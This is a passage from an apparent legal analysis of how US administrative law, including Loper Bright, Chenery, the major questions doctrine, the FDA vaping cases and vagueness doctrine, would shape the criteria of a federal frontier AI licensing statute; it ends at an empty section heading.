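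| Context | Other provisions on service and facilities | Too few frequencies; fair shares for states | Staged permits; a watchful committee of Congress | Thresholds for harm and computing power |
| Established practice | Decades of ICC regulation | Earlier licensing by the Commerce Department | Years of government work on reactors | A few years of mostly voluntary testing |
| Published rules | Not important to the decision | Rules on network contracts | A rule on safety findings at each stage | None yet |

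The most obvious difference between radio and frontier AI licensing is that radio frequencies were scarce, so the FCC had to refuse some applicants. Frankfurter also used scarcity to answer the networks' free speech argument. One company's release of a frontier model does not prevent another's, and an AI agency could in principle approve every application or none. It would have no rival applicants to compare, so "public interest" would lose much of the meaning it had in *NBC*. But a public-interest standard can be valid without scarcity, because the railroad case did not depend on it.

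Congress gave the government a monopoly on producing fissionable material in 1946 and opened the nuclear power industry to private companies only in 1954. The AEC therefore knew a lot about reactors before it had to license anyone else's. In frontier AI, the companies built the technology and still know the most about it. A court might therefore trust an AI agency's technical judgment less than the AEC's, especially in the first few years, when most of the agency's evaluators would be new.

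The NRC also developed a way to express its safety aims in numbers. Under a policy it adopted in 1986, a reactor accident should add no more than a tenth of one percent to a nearby resident's risk of sudden accidental death. If that risk from other accidents is about 5 in 10,000 a year, the goal works out at

$$0.001 \times \frac{5}{10{,}000} = \frac{5}{10{,}000{,}000} \text{ a year.}$$

Engineers can estimate how often pumps and valves fail and compare the result with the goal, although the goal is not the legal definition of adequate protection. Nobody can yet make a convincing estimate of the chance that an AI model will help someone cause a catastrophe. In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Daniel Carpenter and Carson Ezell argue that approval schemes modeled on drug regulation fit frontier AI poorly for several reasons, including deep uncertainty about the harms and the difficulty of defining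 the product that needs approval.

A defender of AI licensing can reply that the older standards were also new when the Supreme Court upheld them. The Court approved the radio criterion six years after Congress enacted it. It decided *Power Reactor* 25 years before the NRC adopted its safety goals. At the time of that decision, the AEC admitted that it could not yet say whether the plant would be safe. In both fields, the Court treated rapid change as a reason to give the agency discretion, and it did not require a settled measure of risk first.

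This seems a good answer to the claim that "adequate protection" would be too vague for AI, but a weaker one to a developer who says its own application was wrongly refused, because an agency with a valid standard must still explain how it applied that standard to the evidence. The early radio regulators also had an easier job in one respect, since anyone with a receiver could hear the interference they were trying to prevent. And in *Power Reactor*, the Court was generous partly because it deferred to the AEC's reading of its own statute, and courts no longer owe agencies that deference.

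## Who decides what the criteria mean after Loper Bright

The agency and an applicant may agree about the facts but disagree about what a word in the licensing statute means. For forty years, courts often accepted an agency's reading if it was reasonable, even if the judges would have read the word differently. Since Loper Bright was decided in June 2024, courts have had to decide such questions themselves. Congress can still leave some of them to the agency, but it has to do so in the words of the statute.

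### From Chevron to Loper Bright

The old rule came from *Chevron v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1984). The Clean Air Act required permits for new or modified "stationary sources" of pollution. The EPA let states treat a whole plant as one source, so a company could modify one piece of equipment without a permit if the plant's total emissions did not rise. The Supreme Court upheld this reading using a two-step test. A court first asked whether Congress had directly answered the question, and if so, applied that answer. If the statute was silent or ambiguous, the court had to accept any permissible reading by the agency. The Court later explained that it presumed Congress wanted agencies to resolve ambiguities in the statutes they administer.

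*Loper Bright*, the case that ended *Chevron*, was about who pays for observers on herring boats. Federal law lets the government require fishing boats to carry observers who collect data for managing the fishery. It names three groups that must pay for their observers, and Atlantic herring boats are not among them. The National Marine Fisheries Service nevertheless adopted a rule that sometimes required herring boats to hire their own monitors, at up to $710 a day. The agency estimated that this could cut an owner's annual returns by up to 20%. Two federal appeals courts applied *Chevron* and upheld the rule.

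In the Supreme Court's *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), Chief Justice Roberts wrote for six justices that *Chevron* had been a mistake. Section 706 of the APA directs the reviewing court to "decide all relevant questions of law". It requires deference to an agency's factual findings and policy choices, but sets no deferential standard for questions of law. Roberts also rejected *Chevron*'s presumption that Congress meant ambiguities to give agencies interpretive power, because many ambiguities are unintended. Judges must use the ordinary tools of interpretation to find the best reading of a statute, and any other reading an agency offers "is not permissible".

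Courts can still give weight to an agency's view of its statute. In *Skidmore v. Swift & Co.* (1944), the Supreme Court held that the weight depends on how thoroughly the agency considered the question, how well it reasoned and how consistent it has been. These factors give the agency's view "power to persuade, if lacking power to control". *Loper Bright* keeps this approach and adds that a reading may be especially useful if the agency adopted it soon after the statute passed and has kept it since. A court would therefore give almost no weight to the one-line denial letter the applicant received, and a new AI agency has good reason to explain early what it thinks its statute means.

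The change covers only questions of law, which are not always easy to separate from questions of fact. Suppose the statute excludes help that is "publicly available", and the laboratory procedure that testers extracted from the applicant's model resembles one in an expensive textbook. A court would normally defer somewhat to the agency on whether the two procedures are similar, because that is a factual question. But whether a book that few people can afford is "publicly available" depends on what the statute means, so the court would decide that independently.

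Justice Kagan, dissenting, thought this line made little sense in practice, because agencies work out what a term means by applying it to particular cases. She pointed to a 1944 decision in which the Court accepted a labor board's finding that newsboys were "employees". The majority called that a judgment bound up with the facts, while Kagan saw it as a ruling on what "employee" means. An AI agency would have an incentive to present its readings as findings of fact, and applicants would have an incentive to present them as legal interpretations.

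### Discretion that Congress grants in words

The most useful passage in *Loper Bright* for anyone drafting a licensing bill is about two paragraphs long. Roberts accepts that the best reading of a statute may be that Congress gave the agency a choice. He describes three ways in which Congress has done this:

- It can expressly tell the agency to define a term. One of the Court's examples is a nuclear safety law about defects that could create a substantial safety hazard, "as defined by regulations which the Commission shall promulgate".
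- It can let the agency make rules to "fill up the details" of a scheme.
- It can have the agency regulate under a flexible word such as "appropriate" or "reasonable".

A court reviewing a decision under such a provision works in this order:

1. It finds the delegation. The judges read the statute independently to see whether Congress gave the agency a choice, and about what.
2. It fixes the boundaries of that choice, which may come from the rest of the statute, from other laws or from the Constitution.
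3. It checks that the agency engaged in reasoned decision-making within those boundaries. The judges do not ask whether they would have made the same choice.

Under the adequate-protection wording (B), for example, a court would probably find that "adequate" lets the agency choose how much protection to require. The limits on that choice would include the statute's subject, which again excludes job losses. The agency would then have to explain why the applicant's safeguards fell short of the level it had chosen.

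The public-interest wording (A) and the balancing test (C) also call for the agency's judgment, although a court would decide what kinds of interest or benefit count. The fixed test (D) leaves the agency the least discretion. If Congress names a cyberattack test but does not specify the setup, a court could treat the choice between the applicant's two scores as a question of law. The agency's engineers might know far more about such tests than any judge, but their opinion would only be persuasive. Congress could avoid this by letting the agency prescribe the testing conditions.

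### What courts have done with the passage

The Supreme Court had agreed to decide only whether to keep *Chevron*, so the question of whether the herring boats had to pay went back to the lower courts. In July 2025, Judge William E. Smith upheld the rule again in the companion case, *Relentless Inc. v. U.S. Department of Commerce*, this time without deference.

He relied mainly on a clause that lets fishery plans include other measures "necessary and appropriate for the conservation and management of the fishery". In his view, this plainly gave the agency broad discretion. The statute's ten national standards, another statute on regulatory procedure and the Constitution limited that discretion. He confirmed earlier rulings that the agency had stayed within these limits and reasoned properly. He also noted that the statute penalizes boat owners who fail to pay for observers, which would make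 little sense if Congress had not expected owners to pay.

The owners replied that Congress had required other boats to pay for observers but not theirs, and that "necessary and appropriate" could not let the government do whatever it wants at sea. Smith agreed with the second point but thought their reading would leave the clause with no effect. His answer to the first seems weaker, since a court could treat Congress's list of who must pay as one of the boundaries. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce has asked the First Circuit to rule for the owners, and its *Relentless Inc. v. Department of Commerce* (2026) still listed the appeal as pending in August 2026. Until the First Circuit rules, drafters should be careful about relying on a catch-all clause for an important power.

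The Supreme Court also left an agency broad discretion in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025), a case about the environmental review of a planned railroad in Utah. Mulvey and Pepson (2026) note in *A New Age Dawns on First Street* that the opinion confirms that courts generally review an agency's reading of a statute de novo, meaning from scratch. But the statute in this case required a "detailed" statement of environmental effects, and the Court left it mostly to the agency to decide how much detail a particular case needed. Courts would probably treat an AI statute that required a "detailed" or "sufficient" safety evaluation similarly.

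Agencies have done worse in court when their rules depended on a particular reading of a term that Congress had not left them to define. In January 2025, the Sixth Circuit struck down the FCC's net neutrality rules, which treated internet access as a "telecommunications service", a category open to heavy regulation. Congress had defined both that term and its lightly regulated alternative, "information service". Under *Chevron*, the D.C. Circuit had upheld the stricter classification in 2016 and the lighter one in 2019 as permissible readings of the statute. The Sixth Circuit instead decided for itself that internet access was an information service.

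The Supreme Court's main refusal so far to recognize a claimed delegation of power came in February 2026, when it held that a power to "regulate ... importation" did not let the President impose tariffs. That case also involved the major questions doctrine.

*Harmonizing Delegation and Deference After Loper Bright* (Hickman and Wildermuth, 2025) suggests a way to predict such results. It argues that courts should look at the clause that gives the agency power to act before they look at the term the agency is interpreting. If Congress gave specific authority, such as an instruction to make rules on a named subject, the court should ask only whether the agency acted reasonably within the limits of that authority. If the agency has only a general power to make rules for carrying out the act, the court should interpret the statute independently. If the authority is a hybrid of the two, the court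 should apply the more restrained reasonableness review.

Their scheme is a proposal that courts have not settled on. Some provisions will be hard to classify, such as the herring clause, which has very general wording but a narrow subject. Even so, an AI bill would probably protect the agency's choices much better by telling it to "prescribe by regulation the conditions for each required test" than by letting it make any rules "necessary to carry out this Act".

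### Powers too large for vague words

Flexible words are sometimes not enough, because the major questions doctrine requires clear authorization for powers of vast economic or political significance.

The leading case is *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022). The Clean Air Act requires the EPA to base limits for power plants on the "best system of emission reduction". The EPA had traditionally read this to mean ways of making each plant run more cleanly. In 2015, it decided that the best system included moving electricity production from coal to natural gas, wind and solar power. The Supreme Court rejected that reading 6–3. It thought Congress was unlikely to have let the EPA restructure the country's electricity supply through a little-used section, especially since Congress had considered similar programs and not enacted them. In a line that *Loper Bright* later quoted, the Court said that Congress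 rarely grants extraordinary regulatory powers through "modest words" or "vague terms".

The 2026 tariff case was the Supreme Court's *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026). President Trump had declared emergencies over drug trafficking and trade deficits, and imposed tariffs under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. The Regulatory Review's *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine* (2026) divides the justices into three camps:

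- Roberts, Gorsuch and Barrett held that the act did not authorize the tariffs, relying partly on the major questions doctrine.
- Kagan, Sotomayor and Jackson agreed with the result but did not join the parts of Roberts's opinion about the doctrine.
- Thomas, Alito and Kavanaugh dissented.

The majority held that a power to regulate importation does not include a power to tax. According to the law firm Venable (2026), Roberts added in his three-justice section that tariffs involve the "core congressional power of the purse", which a reasonable reader would expect Congress to delegate clearly. The case therefore did not produce a majority for applying the major questions doctrine, but it did not weaken *West Virginia* much, because all three dissenters had joined the *West Virginia* majority.

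The justices also disagree about how the doctrine works. Gorsuch has treated it as a rule that Congress must speak clearly before an agency can have such a power. Barrett has described it more modestly, as reading words in context and with common sense. Notice & Comment finds that for most of the justices, the significance of a power is not enough by itself to trigger the doctrine, so an agency would not lose merely because AI is important.

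The major questions doctrine would be a serious problem for an agency that tried to base a licensing system on an old statute. For example, the Commerce Department might claim that its power to control technology exports lets it require approval for every release of a frontier model inside the United States. Unless the statute's exemption from APA review kept the case out of court, judges would probably doubt that Congress had granted that power in a law about exports. Declaring an emergency might not help, since the President lost the tariff case under an emergency statute.

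An express AI licensing act would largely remove this objection. If Congress writes that nobody may release a frontier model without the agency's approval, the agency has the clear authorization the doctrine requires, and challenges to its discretion would fall mainly under the separate constitutional limit on delegation. The doctrine could apply again if the agency read the new act too broadly. A power to set license conditions for safety reasons would probably cover a requirement for stronger protection against theft, but would be much less likely to cover a national limit on building data centers.

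### When small harms add up

Suppose the agency now explains the denial to the applicant more fully. It admits that no single cyberattack using the model would be very destructive. But it predicts about 50,000 extra break-ins a year at small businesses, costing an average of $30,000 each, or $1.5 billion a year. It argues that "catastrophic risk" includes gradual harm from many small incidents. The applicant replies that a catastrophe is one very bad event.

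If the statute uses the adequate-protection wording (B) and leaves "catastrophic risk" undefined, the court has to find the best reading. The applicant can point out that people normally use "catastrophe" for something sudden and severe. It can also argue that, on the agency's reading, ordinary cars would pose a catastrophic risk, since road accidents kill tens of thousands of Americans a year. The agency can answer that victims are harmed just as much when their losses come separately, and that people also call slow disasters, such as the collapse of a fishery, catastrophic.

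The word "adequate" lets the agency choose how much protection to require, but not what the protection must guard against, so it does not help the agency here. Under *Skidmore*, a court would give the agency's reading some weight if the agency had adopted and explained it soon after the act passed, but very little if it first appeared in the denial. The applicant would probably win. Even if small attacks became more common a few years later, the agency could not return to the broader reading, because *Loper Bright* treats a statute's meaning as fixed when Congress enacts it.

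If Congress had defined the term to require harm from a single incident, as the July FRONTIER Act does, the applicant would win easily. The agency might be right that the small attacks are the greater danger, but it would have to ask Congress to amend the definition.

But a definition helps only if it covers the point in dispute. If Congress wrote "more than $1 billion in damage" and did not mention incidents, the agency's total would be well above the threshold and its reading might be the best one. The court would then have to decide over what period to add up the damage, and whether to count an attack that the criminals could have carried out without the model. Congress might not have thought about either question.

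Finally, suppose the statute covers "catastrophic risk, as the Secretary defines it by regulation", and the Secretary has already issued a regulation that counts related incidents together if they cause more than $1 billion in damage within a year. The agency would probably win. The court would ask only whether the definition was within the limits of the power the statute gave the Secretary and whether the Secretary had given good reasons for it, not whether it was the best reading of "catastrophic risk".

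Those limits still apply when the Secretary defines "catastrophic." The word has some meaning of its own, so a regulation that covered any loss above $10,000 would fail. A regulation that counted gradual job losses across the economy might fail too, and could raise a major question. The Secretary must also define the term by regulation, as Congress specified. If the broader meaning first appeared in the applicant's denial letter, the agency would again have to argue that it was the best reading of an undefined term.

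### Weaker regulation or different drafting

Kagan expected *Loper Bright* to shift a great deal of power to judges, giving courts a commanding role on questions such as "What rules are going to constrain the development of A.I.?" She doubted that judges were suited to that role. For example, she thought the Food and Drug Administration's scientists could decide better than a court whether a particular chain of amino acids counts as a "protein". A similar question about AI might be whether the computing power used to train a model includes the computing power used to generate its training data.

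Others think the decision changed less than that. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *After Chevron* (2024) points out that *Chevron* mattered only when a court disagreed with an agency's reading but considered it reasonable. It never governed an agency's use of discretion that Congress had expressly granted. On this view, if Congress wants an AI agency to have discretion, it only needs to say so. Hickman and Wildermuth take a middle position, rejecting both the idea that *Loper Bright* has destroyed agencies' ability to regulate and the idea that it merely changed the Court's language.

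The drafting view seems mostly right for a new AI statute. There are no decades of AI regulation that depended on *Chevron*, and Congress can write the delegations it wants, knowing how *Loper Bright* changed the law. Kagan's prediction is more accurate for officials who try to regulate AI under older laws, because the drafters of those laws did not know they would need to be so explicit.

Better drafting may be hard to achieve even in a new statute. Kagan noted that Congress sometimes leaves a phrase ambiguous because its members cannot agree, and each side hopes to win the argument at the agency. Courts now resolve these disputes, which under *Chevron* usually went to the agency. Giving the agency an express power to define the term would reveal the disagreement that the vague phrase was meant to hide. Courts may also read express powers narrowly. Mulvey and Pepson, one of whom was lead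 counsel for challengers in *Loper Bright*, expect the decision to be important in keeping agencies within the terms of their delegations.

*Loper Bright* protects developers from an agency that changes the meaning of "catastrophic risk" after each election, as happened with the rules on internet access. But developers may have to wait for a court to settle a term, and its answer could depend more on which judges hear the case. Kagan cited research showing that *Chevron* had made judges of different political leanings more likely to agree. A developer planning a large training run might prefer a clear regulation it dislikes to several years of litigation over the statute's best reading.

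## Setting criteria by rule, by guidance or case by case

A regulation gives developers the clearest criteria, but an agency does not always have to write one. It can instead publish guidance, which states its views but does not bind as a rule does, or work out its criteria as it decides applications.

| | Rule | Guidance | Case-by-case decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | Anyone who comments on the proposal | The agency, plus outsiders if it invites them | The agency and the applicant |
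| Time needed | Often a year or more | Days to months | As long as the application takes |
| Whom it binds | Applicants and the agency | Formally, nobody | The applicant, and later applicants as precedent |
| How the agency changes it | Another round of notice and comment | A new document | A later decision that explains the departure |

The applicant's two cyberattack scores illustrate the three options. A rule could require every developer to report the score its model gets with software tools. Guidance could recommend reporting it. If the agency decides case by case, the applicant may learn only from its denial letter that this score counted.

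### Making policy in a single case

In the leading case on this choice, managers of a utility holding company bought its preferred stock while the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) was considering plans to reorganize the company. The purchases would have given them more than 10% of the new company's common stock. Nobody accused them of fraud, and no rule forbade the purchases, but the SEC refused to let them convert their shares as other holders could. The SEC first relied on principles it thought courts had established. The Supreme Court found that courts had not established them and sent the case back in 1943. The SEC then reached the same result based on its own experience with reorganizations.

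The managers argued that the SEC could ban such purchases only by a general rule for the future. In *SEC v. Chenery Corp.* (1947), the Supreme Court disagreed. Justice Murphy wrote that agencies should make new standards by rule as far as possible, but he gave three situations in which they need to go case by case:

- a problem comes up that the agency could not reasonably have foreseen;
- the agency has too little experience to commit itself to a firm rule; or
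- the problem is too specialized and varied for a rule to capture.

All three describe the first years of frontier AI licensing rather well. The managers lost a profit over conduct that was lawful as far as they knew, and Murphy answered that courts must weigh that unfairness against the harm of a result that defeats the statute.

In *NLRB v. Bell Aerospace* (1974), the Supreme Court confirmed that the choice between rules and case-by-case decisions belongs to the agency. It let the federal labor board decide in a single case whether a company's buyers were managers without union rights. But the Court noted that the board was not imposing fines or damages, or new liability for past acts done in good-faith reliance on its earlier statements. A first-time applicant for an AI license could seldom use those exceptions, because a denial only restricts what it may do next. A developer fined for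 following the agency's earlier advice would have a much better argument.

Some scholars think courts have read too much into *Chenery*. Lawson and Postell (2024) argue that lawmaking through individual decisions raises constitutional questions serious enough to justify a strong presumption against it.

### A rule that shortens the hearing

An agency can also use a rule to take an issue out of its hearings. In 1953, the FCC adopted a rule that nobody could own more than five television stations. On the same day, it dismissed an application from Storer Broadcasting, which already had five and wanted another in Miami. Storer objected that the Communications Act entitled every applicant to a "full hearing" before a denial.

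In *United States v. Storer Broadcasting Co.* (1956), the Supreme Court upheld the rule. It held that the FCC could settle a general question in advance despite the hearing requirement, so long as an applicant could ask for a waiver and get a hearing if it gave adequate reasons. On remand, Judge Bazelon likewise read the decision as upholding the limit because it was not absolute.

An AI agency could likewise adopt a maximum cyberattack score by rule. Even if the statute promised a full hearing, an applicant could not use it to argue that the maximum was too strict, only that its model met the maximum or that its safeguards justified a waiver. This would save the agency from repeating the same argument with every developer, but the FCC took more than five years to adopt its rule after proposing it in August 1948.

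### The e-cigarette applications

The Supreme Court's *Food and Drug Administration v. Wages and White Lion Investments, L.L.C.* (2025) describes how the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) used all three methods on e-cigarettes. A 2009 statute keeps new tobacco products off the market unless the FDA finds them "appropriate for the protection of the public health". The FDA must consider how many existing users a product will help quit and how many new users it will attract.

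In 2016, the FDA extended the statute to e-cigarettes, which made it illegal to keep selling most of them without authorization. The agency delayed enforcement so that companies could apply, and later tried to extend the deadline to 2022 through guidance. A federal court in Maryland imposed an earlier deadline, which eventually became 9 September 2020. More than 500 companies applied, for over 6.5 million products.

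The FDA gave the companies plenty of advice before the filing deadline, but no final rule. At a public meeting in 2018, officials told them that the FDA required no specific studies. In guidance issued in June 2019, the FDA allowed alternatives to long-term studies but warned that literature reviews were "a less robust form of support". The Regulatory Review's *Nothing to See Here, Move Along* (2025) notes that the guidance opened with a boxed statement that applicants could use other approaches, and that it distinguished what the statute "requires" from what the FDA "recommends". The FDA proposed a rule on the contents of applications in 2019 and finalized it on 5 October 2021, almost 13 months after the deadline.

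By then the mass denials had begun. Under an internal FDA memorandum of 9 July 2021, an application had a "fatal flaw" if it contained neither a randomized trial nor a study that followed the same users over time. A second memorandum, on 17 August, allowed for other strong evidence, but the FDA withdrew it eight days later. On 26 August, the FDA announced that it had denied applications for about 55,000 flavored products from three companies. It estimates that its first wave of denials covered 320 applicants and about 1.2 million products.

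The FDA refused applications from companies including Triton Distribution and Vapetasia, which sold e-cigarette liquids such as "Killer Kustard Blueberry". Both had filed on the last day with a literature review, and Vapetasia had added a survey in which about 83% of respondents said e-cigarettes had helped them quit smoking. The FDA answered that the companies had not shown that their flavors benefited adults more than tobacco-flavored products would. Their own review had found too little evidence to tell whether flavors help people quit. The FDA had also not looked, "for the sake of efficiency", at their plans for keeping the products away from minors, although it had called such plans critical.

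The companies sued, claiming that the FDA had changed its requirements after they had filed. The full Fifth Circuit agreed with them in 2024.

### When an agency has changed its position

The Supreme Court unanimously set that judgment aside in April 2025. Justice Alito treated the dispute as one about changes of position, which call for two questions:

1. Did the agency change an existing policy?
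2. If so, did it show that it knew it was changing, give good reasons, and take account of serious reliance on the old policy?

The agency does not have to prove the new policy is better than the old one. The Court compared the FDA's earlier statements on four subjects with its denials.

| Subject | What the FDA had told companies | What it did in 2021 | Supreme Court |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific evidence | No particular study necessary, but other evidence must be rigorous | Rejected the review and the survey | No change |
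| Comparisons | Compare with similar and different products | Insisted on a comparison with tobacco flavors | No change; a natural consequence of the guidance |
| Type of device | Enforcement would focus on cartridges | Refused flavored liquids for refillable devices too | No change, and good reasons in any case |
| Marketing plans | Plans are "critical" | Did not evaluate them | FDA did not contest the error; the Fifth Circuit must reconsider whether it was harmless |

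The FDA fared best in court on the issues where it had made the fewest firm commitments. Alito complained that it was hard to find any specific commitment "in all this verbiage", and an agency that never sets a clear test cannot easily contradict one. The FDA ran into trouble over marketing plans, because there it had been definite. Justice Sotomayor, concurring, thought the FDA had given applicants reasonable flexibility and had not been working out its position as it went. Lawyers for an AI agency could draw the unfortunate conclusion from this case that vague guidance is safer than useful guidance.

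The ruling would also make it hard for the AI applicant to challenge a change in the agency's criteria. If guidance had let developers report either cyberattack score, a denial for leaving out the higher one would be a change, but if it had said only that scores should be "robust", the denial would probably count as an application of the guidance. Even if the applicant showed a change, it would struggle to show serious reliance. The Court contrasted the vape companies with an industry that had relied on one policy for decades, which no applicant in the first round of a new licensing scheme could have done. If the applicant suspected that staff were following a secret memorandum, it would need a "strong showing of bad faith" before a court would question the agency's denial.

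The Court did not decide whether the FDA should have set its requirements by notice and comment, or whether the lack of clear notice violated due process. Because neither side disputed it, the Court assumed that the change-in-position doctrine applies to nonbinding guidance. It also gave the Fifth Circuit little help in deciding when an agency's error is harmless, as The Regulatory Review's *Recent E-Cigarette Decision Leaves Unanswered Questions* (2025) points out.

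### Whether repeated denials amount to a rule

The Fifth Circuit addressed the first of those questions on 19 August 2026, in *NicQuid v. FDA*. It held that the FDA's demand for a comparison with tobacco flavors was a substantive rule that required notice and comment, and it set aside denials in seven cases. Continuum of Risk's *Fifth Circuit Vacates FDA PMTA Denials, Reinforces APA Limits on Informal Adjudication*, a post by the winning companies' law firm, lists the evidence that persuaded the court: the number of denials, the internal memoranda, and the FDA's consistent refusal of applications that lacked the comparison. The FDA may still consider comparative evidence, and the ruling did not put any product on the market.

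According to Tobacco Law Blog's *Fifth Circuit Finds FDA's Flavored ENDS PMTA Standard Requires Notice-and-Comment Rulemaking* (2026), the Fifth Circuit addressed *Chenery* by reasoning that even if an agency may make such a rule through formal adjudication, which gives the affected parties notice and a hearing, it may not do so through informal adjudication. *Bell Aerospace* gives this distinction some support, because the Supreme Court stressed in that case that the company and its buyers had a full opportunity to be heard.

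But the holding puts agencies in an awkward position, because an agency that treats similar applications alike will always look a little as if it is following a rule. Two months earlier, another panel of the same court had described the FDA's standard as "a balancing test, not a ban". According to FDA Law Blog, that panel saw the standard as the FDA's method of applying the statute's public-health test, not as a fixed requirement for a product's characteristics. The panel was deciding only whether the tobacco statute's own rulemaking procedure applied, so the two rulings do not formally conflict, but a balancing test is hard to reconcile with a binding rule. The FDA had also won in the Ninth Circuit nine days before *NicQuid*, when the court rejected a challenge to one of the agency's orders in *Drip More LLC v. FDA* (Huie, 2026).

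An AI agency would have far fewer applicants, so a pattern of identical denials would take longer to appear. A memorandum telling staff to refuse every model above a certain score would put the agency at legal risk much sooner. If the statute sent all lawsuits to the courts in Washington, as section 8 of the July FRONTIER Act does, *NicQuid* would not bind those courts, though a developer's lawyers would cite it.

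### Tests that go out of date

The FDA's rule on applications took about two years from proposal to completion, and the Fifth Circuit was still hearing a challenge to it in 2026. The FDA won, according to Tobacco Reporter's *Fifth Circuit Affirms FDA's Vape Rule*. Vape liquids change little in two years, but if an AI agency took that long over a cyberattack test, the first models to face it would be several generations newer than those it was designed for. They might use tools that the test did not account for, and developers might have trained them on its questions, deliberately or not.

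Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* of the July FRONTIER Act lists three rulemakings that the Under Secretary would have to complete within 180 days each: minimum requirements for developers' safety frameworks, the licensing of independent verifiers, and criteria for when a changed model or framework counts as substantially modified. If the agency spent 60 days drafting and allowed 60 for comments, it would have 60 left to answer them and publish the final rule. That is possible, but an office that does not exist yet would have to do all three at once. The summary gives no deadline for revising the rules afterwards, though for AI tests such a deadline may matter more than the first one.

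Guidance avoids most of this delay. In May 2026, the FDA issued six pages of guidance on its enforcement priorities for unauthorized tobacco products without first asking for comments. Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids (2026), which is suing, alleges that the guidance lets potentially thousands of products stay on sale indefinitely without the authorization that Congress required. With guidance, an AI agency could update its tests just as quickly, or drop them under political pressure.

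### Making rules easier to update

Congress can list in the statute what every application must establish, such as resistance to theft and limits on help with biological weapons, and have the agency choose the tests by rule. The rule could fix the capability to measure, the conditions and the maximum score, and let evaluators replace individual questions as often as they like. Developers could then comment on everything important without seeing the questions in advance.

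The statute could also make each test expire after, say, a year unless the agency renewed it. That would make the agency review its tests regularly, but a missed renewal would leave a gap, so Congress would need to provide a fallback, probably a decision under the general safety standard.

Under *Storer*, a waiver is close to essential if the statute promises a hearing. A waiver helps a developer whose high score no longer indicates much danger, but it does not stop a dangerous model that passes the test. The agency would therefore also need express power to ask for more evidence when it sees a risk the test does not measure.

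Transition periods matter more when criteria can be revised quickly. The e-cigarette companies filed under one set of documents and received decisions a year later, after the FDA's thinking had changed. An AI statute could apply the tests in force on the day of filing, with an exception for serious dangers discovered since. It should also cover models already public when it takes effect. Otherwise the agency will start as the FDA did, with many unlicensed products already on the market and a deadline that somebody else sets.

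Criteria could also come from outside technical standards. The July FRONTIER Act requires developers' safety frameworks to incorporate widely accepted national, international and industry methods, so the duty can grow as practice improves. But developers and the agency may disagree about what is widely accepted, especially for a test that is six months old. Naming a particular standard in a rule would be clearer, but federal publication rules tie the reference to one edition, and adopting a new edition requires a new rule. If Congress made future editions binding automatically, it would give power to a private body and invite the constitutional challenge that the horse-racing law has faced.

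### Updating adequate protection and a fixed test

The adequate-protection wording (B) is easy to update. If models develop a new way of evading their safeguards, the agency can rely on *Chenery* to ask the next applicant about it, then publish guidance, and write a rule once it has seen a few cases. The first applicant to face the new demand bears most of the burden.

Under the fixed test (D), an agency's discretion depends on who sets the numbers. If Congress writes the tests and scores into the statute, only Congress can change them, and a recent tobacco case suggests that an agency would have little room to depart from them. Congress had prescribed nine warnings for cigarette packages and given the FDA a limited power to adjust them. The FDA's 2020 rule required eleven. Willett (2026), writing for the Fifth Circuit in *R.J. Reynolds Tobacco Co. v. FDA*, objected that Congress had legislated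 with precision and "an agency treated that precision as optional". Regulatory Oversight's *Fifth Circuit Affirms Postponement of FDA's Cigarette Graphic Health Warning Rule* (2026) reports that the rule remains on hold until the courts reach a final decision. An AI agency that added a fourth test to three in the statute would risk the same objection.

Congress could instead define the capability that no model may have and let the agency set the tests and scores by rule. The agency could then replace an outdated test within months, if it kept to a timetable like the FRONTIER Act's. But a developer starting a long training run would no longer know which test the finished model will have to pass.

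## Fair notice and vagueness

A developer that cannot find out what the agency will demand may have a constitutional claim. The Due Process Clause bars the government from punishing people under a law they could not have understood. A developer can therefore argue that Congress wrote the statute too vaguely for anyone to follow, or that nobody could have foreseen how the agency would read it. If the license restricts speech, the First Amendment also requires definite criteria and, in some cases, quick access to a court.

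Lawyers often conflate these arguments, but they lead to different results. A court that finds a statute void for vagueness stops the agency from enforcing it. If the only problem is that the agency's reading of the statute was unforeseeable, the court cancels the penalty, but the agency can usually apply the same reading from then on. A court can also strike down a law that gives officials open-ended power to license speech, even if they have never misused that power.

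### Vague statutes

In the leading case on vague business regulation, the Supreme Court's *Village of Hoffman Estates et al. v. The Flipside, Hoffman Estates, Inc* (1982), an Illinois village ordinance required a license to sell any item "designed or marketed for use with illegal cannabis or drugs". Flipside, a shop that sold records, jewelry and pipes, sued before the village had enforced the ordinance against anyone.

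The shop, Flipside, lost its vagueness challenge. Justice Thurgood Marshall wrote that a business challenging a whole law as vague must show that it is vague in all its applications, unless the law reaches constitutionally protected conduct. Flipside sold "roach clips", which hold the end of a marijuana cigarette, and displayed the *Marijuana Grower's Guide* close to its pipes. The ordinance plainly covered this conduct, so Flipside could not challenge it on the ground that it might be unclear when applied to others.

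Marshall listed several things that affect how clear a law must be:

- Economic regulation can be less precise. It often covers a narrow subject, businesses can be expected to read the law before they act, and they can ask the regulator what it means.
- Civil penalties allow more vagueness than criminal ones, because a mistake costs less.
- A law that punishes only intentional or knowing conduct is less likely to trap the innocent.
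- A law that threatens free speech or another constitutional right must be clearer. Marshall thought this was perhaps the most important factor.

Rice, in *Reforming Variable Vagueness*, calls these categories blunt, and a frontier AI statute shows why. The licensees would be a handful of companies with large legal departments, which helps the government against a vagueness challenge. The prison terms in the July FRONTIER Act call for more clarity, but they apply only to "willful" violations, which partly makes up for vague wording.

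Most licensing criteria should survive a vagueness challenge. In *Hoffman Estates*, Justice Marshall repeated an older distinction between an imprecise standard that people can still understand and a law that sets no standard at all. "Adequate protection" is imprecise, but a model with no safeguards against helping to build a biological weapon would fail it on any reading. An applicant might not know whether the agency would grant a license, but it would know that it needed one, at least if Congress defined frontier models by computing power.

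Two later opinions help developers a little. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), a criminal case, the Supreme Court held that a vague law is not saved merely because it clearly applies to some conduct. Justice Gorsuch, concurring in *Sessions v. Dimaya* (2018), doubted that courts should tolerate more vagueness in civil laws than in criminal ones, since civil laws can impose ruinous fines or take away a person's professional license. If his view prevailed, courts would be less lenient toward vague economic regulation, though a statute with a comprehensible safety standard would probably still pass.

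### Readings that nobody could foresee

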